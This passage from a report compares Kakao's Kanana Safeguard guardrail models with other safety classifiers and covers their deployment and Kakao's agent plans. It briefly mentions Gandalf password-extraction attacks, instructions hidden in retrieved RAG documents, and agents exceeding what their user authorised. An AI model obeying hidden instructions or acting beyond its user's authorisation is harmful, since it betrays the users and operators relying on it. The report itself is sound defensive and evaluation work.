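| Kanana Safeguard (Kakao) | 8 billion; Prompt 2.1 billion | Korean; Prompt also English | Apache 2.0 | Fixed | One token: safe, or one risk code |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 1 or 8 billion | Eight, without Korean | Llama licences | Fixed, 14 categories | Safe, or unsafe with all matching codes |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 9 billion | English | Gemma terms of use | Fixed, four types of harm | A score for each type |
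| Nemotron Safety Guard (NVIDIA) | 8 billion | Nine, without Korean | NVIDIA and Llama licences | 23 categories; developers can add others | Separate verdicts on message and answer, with category names |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 20 or 120 billion | Not specified | Apache 2.0 | Developer writes them | Written reasoning and a conclusion |
| Shieldstral (Mistral) | 3 billion | 12, including Korean | Apache 2.0 | Developer writes them | One token, yes or no, with a score |

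### Guardrails with a fixed list of risks

Meta's Llama Guard has the design closest to Safeguard-8B. According to Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard*, version 3 takes a user message, with or without the AI's answer, and checks it against 14 categories, most of them from the MLCommons hazard list. It can assign several categories to the same input, whereas Safeguard-8B assigns only one. Meta released version 3 in 2024 and version 4 in 2025. Version 4 has 12 billion parameters and also checks images, which Kakao's models can't do.

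The guardrails use similar category codes with different meanings. S1 means hate in Safeguard-8B, violent crimes in Llama Guard and violence in NVIDIA's guardrail. A developer who replaces one guardrail with another therefore has to rewrite the code that responds to each verdict.

Google's ShieldGemma checks for each type of harm separately and then combines the results. Lee and colleagues at KT note that this can take longer than making a single safe-or-unsafe decision.

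Developers can partly adjust NVIDIA's guardrail. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) explains that the list of categories is part of the prompt and may include hazards absent from the training data, whereas the list in Kakao's template is fixed. NVIDIA's model also judges the user's message and the AI's answer separately. In one example, a user asks in Hindi for an AK-47 for self-defence and the AI refuses. The guardrail labels the message unsafe and the answer safe. A developer would have to run Safeguard-8B twice to get both labels. NVIDIA's template also has room for several turns of a conversation, so the model could catch a harmful request that a user spreads over several messages.

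### Rules that the developer writes

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released on 29 October 2025, has no built-in list of risk categories. Suppose a Korean news site wants to block defamatory comments, which have no category of their own in Kakao's taxonomy. To add one to Safeguard-8B, its developers would have to collect and label many examples, create a new verdict token and retrain the model. If they later changed their definition of defamation, they would have to relabel examples and train it again. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, a classifier of this kind is never given the policy itself and has to infer it from the examples.

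With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developers would work as follows:

1. They write a policy in ordinary language that defines defamation and lists any exceptions.
2. Their software sends the policy and a comment to the model together.
3. The model writes out its reasoning and then its conclusion.
4. The developers read the reasoning behind any mistakes and revise the policy. The new version applies to the next comment, without retraining.

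The third step makes the method much slower than Kakao's one-token verdicts. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes it hard to check everything on a large platform. It also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Kakao's approach therefore makes sense for a common risk with a stable definition, such as hate speech. A written policy is more useful for new risks or for sites with unusual rules, such as OpenAI's example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating.

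OpenAI combines the two approaches in its own products. Small, fast classifiers first pick out content that might be about a sensitive subject such as self-harm, and a reasoning model then examines only that content. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

A Korean service could use Safeguard-8B as the first stage of such a system. If 1% of messages were unsafe, the reasoning model would have to process about 275 of every 10,000 messages at the error rates KT measured on its private test set, and about 4,850 at the rates from Kor Ethical QA. The saving would be much smaller in the second case. The reasoning model could correct false alarms, but it would never receive the harmful messages that Safeguard-8B missed.

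Mistral, a French AI company, showed in August 2026 that adjustable rules don't require long reasoning. As Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains, the developer writes the rule as a question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the model answers yes or no in one token. The software then turns the model's raw scores for the two words, z_yes and z_no, into a single number between 0 and 1:

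score = exp(z_yes)/(exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

A service could block anything that scores above 0.9, for example, and send scores between 0.5 and 0.9 to a human reviewer. To teach the model to follow the exact wording of a rule, Mistral had a language model rewrite safe texts so that each broke one rule but not a very similar one.

The main drawback is that each question covers only one rule. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* recommends asking a separate question for each rule, or one broad question if the developer only needs to know whether the text is unsafe. Checking all seven of Safeguard-8B's categories would take seven passes through a 3-billion-parameter model, roughly two and a half times the computation of one pass through Kakao's 8-billion-parameter model.

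In Mistral's own tests, Shieldstral scored within five points of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model on most benchmarks, without writing any reasoning. It also supports Korean, which weakens Kakao's argument that foreign guardrails neglect the language. But Mistral warns that reliability varies between languages, and its multilingual scores are averages, so they don't show how well the model handles Korean.

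### Later Korean guardrails

Korean developers have also released several alternatives since May 2025, and each addresses a weakness in Kakao's design.

KT built SafetyGuard to check answers while a chatbot is still writing them. Lee and colleagues started with a subtraction. They took the parameters of Llama Guard 3 and subtracted those of Llama 3.1, the ordinary language model of the same design. The difference, which they call a Guard Vector, represents what safety training had changed. They then added it to a version of Llama that the Korean company NCSoft had trained further on Korean text:

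Korean guardrail = Korean Llama + (Llama Guard 3 − Llama 3.1)

They left out a few parts, including the layers that convert words into numbers and back, because these differ between languages. This produced a working Korean guardrail without any labelled Korean examples. Its F1 on KT's private set was 0.916, well above Llama Guard 3's.

The KT team then trained this model on unfinished answers, cut off after 100 characters, 200 characters and so on. If an answer turned harmful partway through, they labelled the shorter versions safe and the longer ones, which included the harmful part, unsafe. A version trained only on complete answers scored 0.988 on complete answers but 0.836 when checking them as they were generated. Safeguard-8B's extra false alarms under streaming may have the same cause, if Kakao trained it only on complete answers. SafetyGuard checks only answers and reports no category,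 so it can't replace Siren or Prompt.

Samsung SDS's SGuard gives developers more control over the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. *SGuard-JailbreakFilter-2B-v1* (2025), a hosting page for Samsung's attack filter, lists confidence scores, so a service can choose its own threshold. Developers can also tell the filter in the prompt to prioritise safety or helpfulness. A bank and a creative-writing app could run the same model with different settings. Kakao set the balance for all users of Prompt by favouring precision. Samsung SDS trained SGuard mainly on Korean and English and released it under the Apache 2.0 licence.

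Marker trained K-SafeGuard from Kanana 1.5 8B, a language model that Kakao released in May 2025. K-SafeGuard classifies whether the user's request is harmful, whether the AI refused it, and whether the AI's answer is harmful. Developers can use the refusal result to measure how often the main model refuses requests. Marker doesn't list any risk categories, so a service can't use K-SafeGuard to respond differently to, say, hate speech and a request for medical advice.

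Safeguard-8B's false alarms probably come from Kakao's training examples and labels rather than from the underlying language model. K-SafeGuard has the same number of parameters and was built from a closely related model, yet it blocked far fewer harmless messages in Marker's test. Marker designed the test, however, so part of the difference may reflect the company's idea of what is harmless.

### Who uses Kakao's guardrails?

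The clearest statement about use comes from a Kakao press release of 26 June 2026, which described Safeguard as "already deployed across Kakao's key AI services" (Kakao, 2026). Kakao didn't name the services there or say how many messages the models check. The claim is plausible because Kakao has a good reason to use its own guardrails, but outsiders can't tell whether all three models are in use or how often they block something.

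Other developers can run the models through any-guardrail, Mozilla.ai's open-source library, which gives different guardrails a common interface. If the library can't find a verdict in a model's output, it treats the text as unsafe. The library's *Kanana Safeguard* page covers Safeguard-8B and Siren but not Prompt. Safeguard-8B is a poor substitute for Prompt because it caught only 35% of the attacks in Mozilla.ai's tests on Gandalf, a collection of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a secret password.

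The organisation that ran those tests had no guardrail of its own in the comparison. Safeguard-8B flagged 49% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 3% for Llama Guard 3. XSTest is in English, so the result is weak evidence of how the model handles Korean, but it is consistent with the false alarms in the Korean tests.

The most concrete plan for use outside Kakao is with kt cloud, KT's cloud-computing subsidiary. The two companies signed a memorandum of understanding on 25 June 2026. Kakao will first put Safeguard on kt cloud's AI platform, along with a system for evaluating the safety of models and one for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The companies will then test the guardrail with real customers, and finally they plan to build a joint platform for managing all the tools.

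The first step is to connect Safeguard to RAG Suite 2.0, which kt cloud launched in April 2026 for public-sector customers. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to a language model before the model answers. A government office could use it to answer questions based on its own regulations.

*KTCorporation Partners with Kakao on AI Safety… Targets Public and Financial Sectors* (Shin, 2026) says that kt cloud "will integrate" Safeguard, although a subheading describes it as "implemented" in the suite. *kt클라우드-카카오, 안전한 공공·금융 AI 만든다* (김, 2026) describes the connection as the first step of the partnership. None of these announcements mentions a customer already using Safeguard, so they show only an intention to deploy it.

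kt cloud chose Kakao's models even though KT has its own guardrail, SafetyGuard, which beat Safeguard-8B in KT's tests. SafetyGuard checks only answers, while Kakao's three models also cover risky questions and prompt attacks. Kakao didn't design its models for a further risk that comes with RAG, which is that someone could hide instructions for the AI in a document the system later retrieves. Safeguard-Prompt checks what the user writes, so it wouldn't check those instructions unless kt cloud also runs it on the documents.

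On 27 August 2026, Kakao's AI safety lead, Kyung-hoon Kim, presented the Safeguard models to a council that advises South Korea's media and communications regulator on protecting users of AI services. The council has 35 members from government, industry, law, universities and civic groups. According to ZDNet Korea's 박수형, they discussed how to combine companies' voluntary safeguards with government support, and the member who chaired the discussion said future legislation should take such technology into account. The ZDNet Korea report mentions no decision to adopt or require Safeguard.

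Kakao promised "consistent updates" at launch, but it doesn't appear to have released a new version of the models as of early December 2026. This matters most for Prompt, because Kakao had planned to raise its recall through updates. Kakao may have improved the versions in its own services, but people who download the open models may not get those changes.

In August 2026, Kakao published safety scores for two small Kanana-2 language models. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation* reports that each scored 0.70 on AssurAI, a Korean benchmark with 9,560 items, ahead of similar-sized models from Google and Alibaba. The test measured how safely the models themselves respond, not how well Safeguard detects unsafe text.

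### Kakao's plans for agents

Kakao's next products will make the limits of Safeguard more important. *"15년간 세상 연결한 카톡, AI로 확장"⋯카카오, 신규 AI 서비스·대거 공개* (정, 2026) describes two services that Kakao presented at its developer conference on 13 October 2026. Kanana Space is an assistant in KakaoTalk that can send messages and manage a calendar, and Kakao wants it to handle orders, bookings and money transfers later. Kanvas lets people create teams of agents on their own computers. Kakao planned to begin closed tests of Kanana Space in December and of Kanvas by the end of the year at the earliest.

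Safeguard can't detect when an agent goes beyond what its user allowed. It would have to compare each action with the user's authorisation before the agent carried it out, and Kakao's template has no slot for either the action or the authorisation.

Some developers are already building guardrails for agents. For example, inclusionAI's *SingGuard-NSFA* is an open framework that combines fast classification with written reasoning. Kakao's AI Safety Initiative 2.0 divides the risks into 12 types, each with its own test scenarios, as 박 reported from the conference. Kim promised step-by-step checks on delegated authority there, but they were still only a plan in October.
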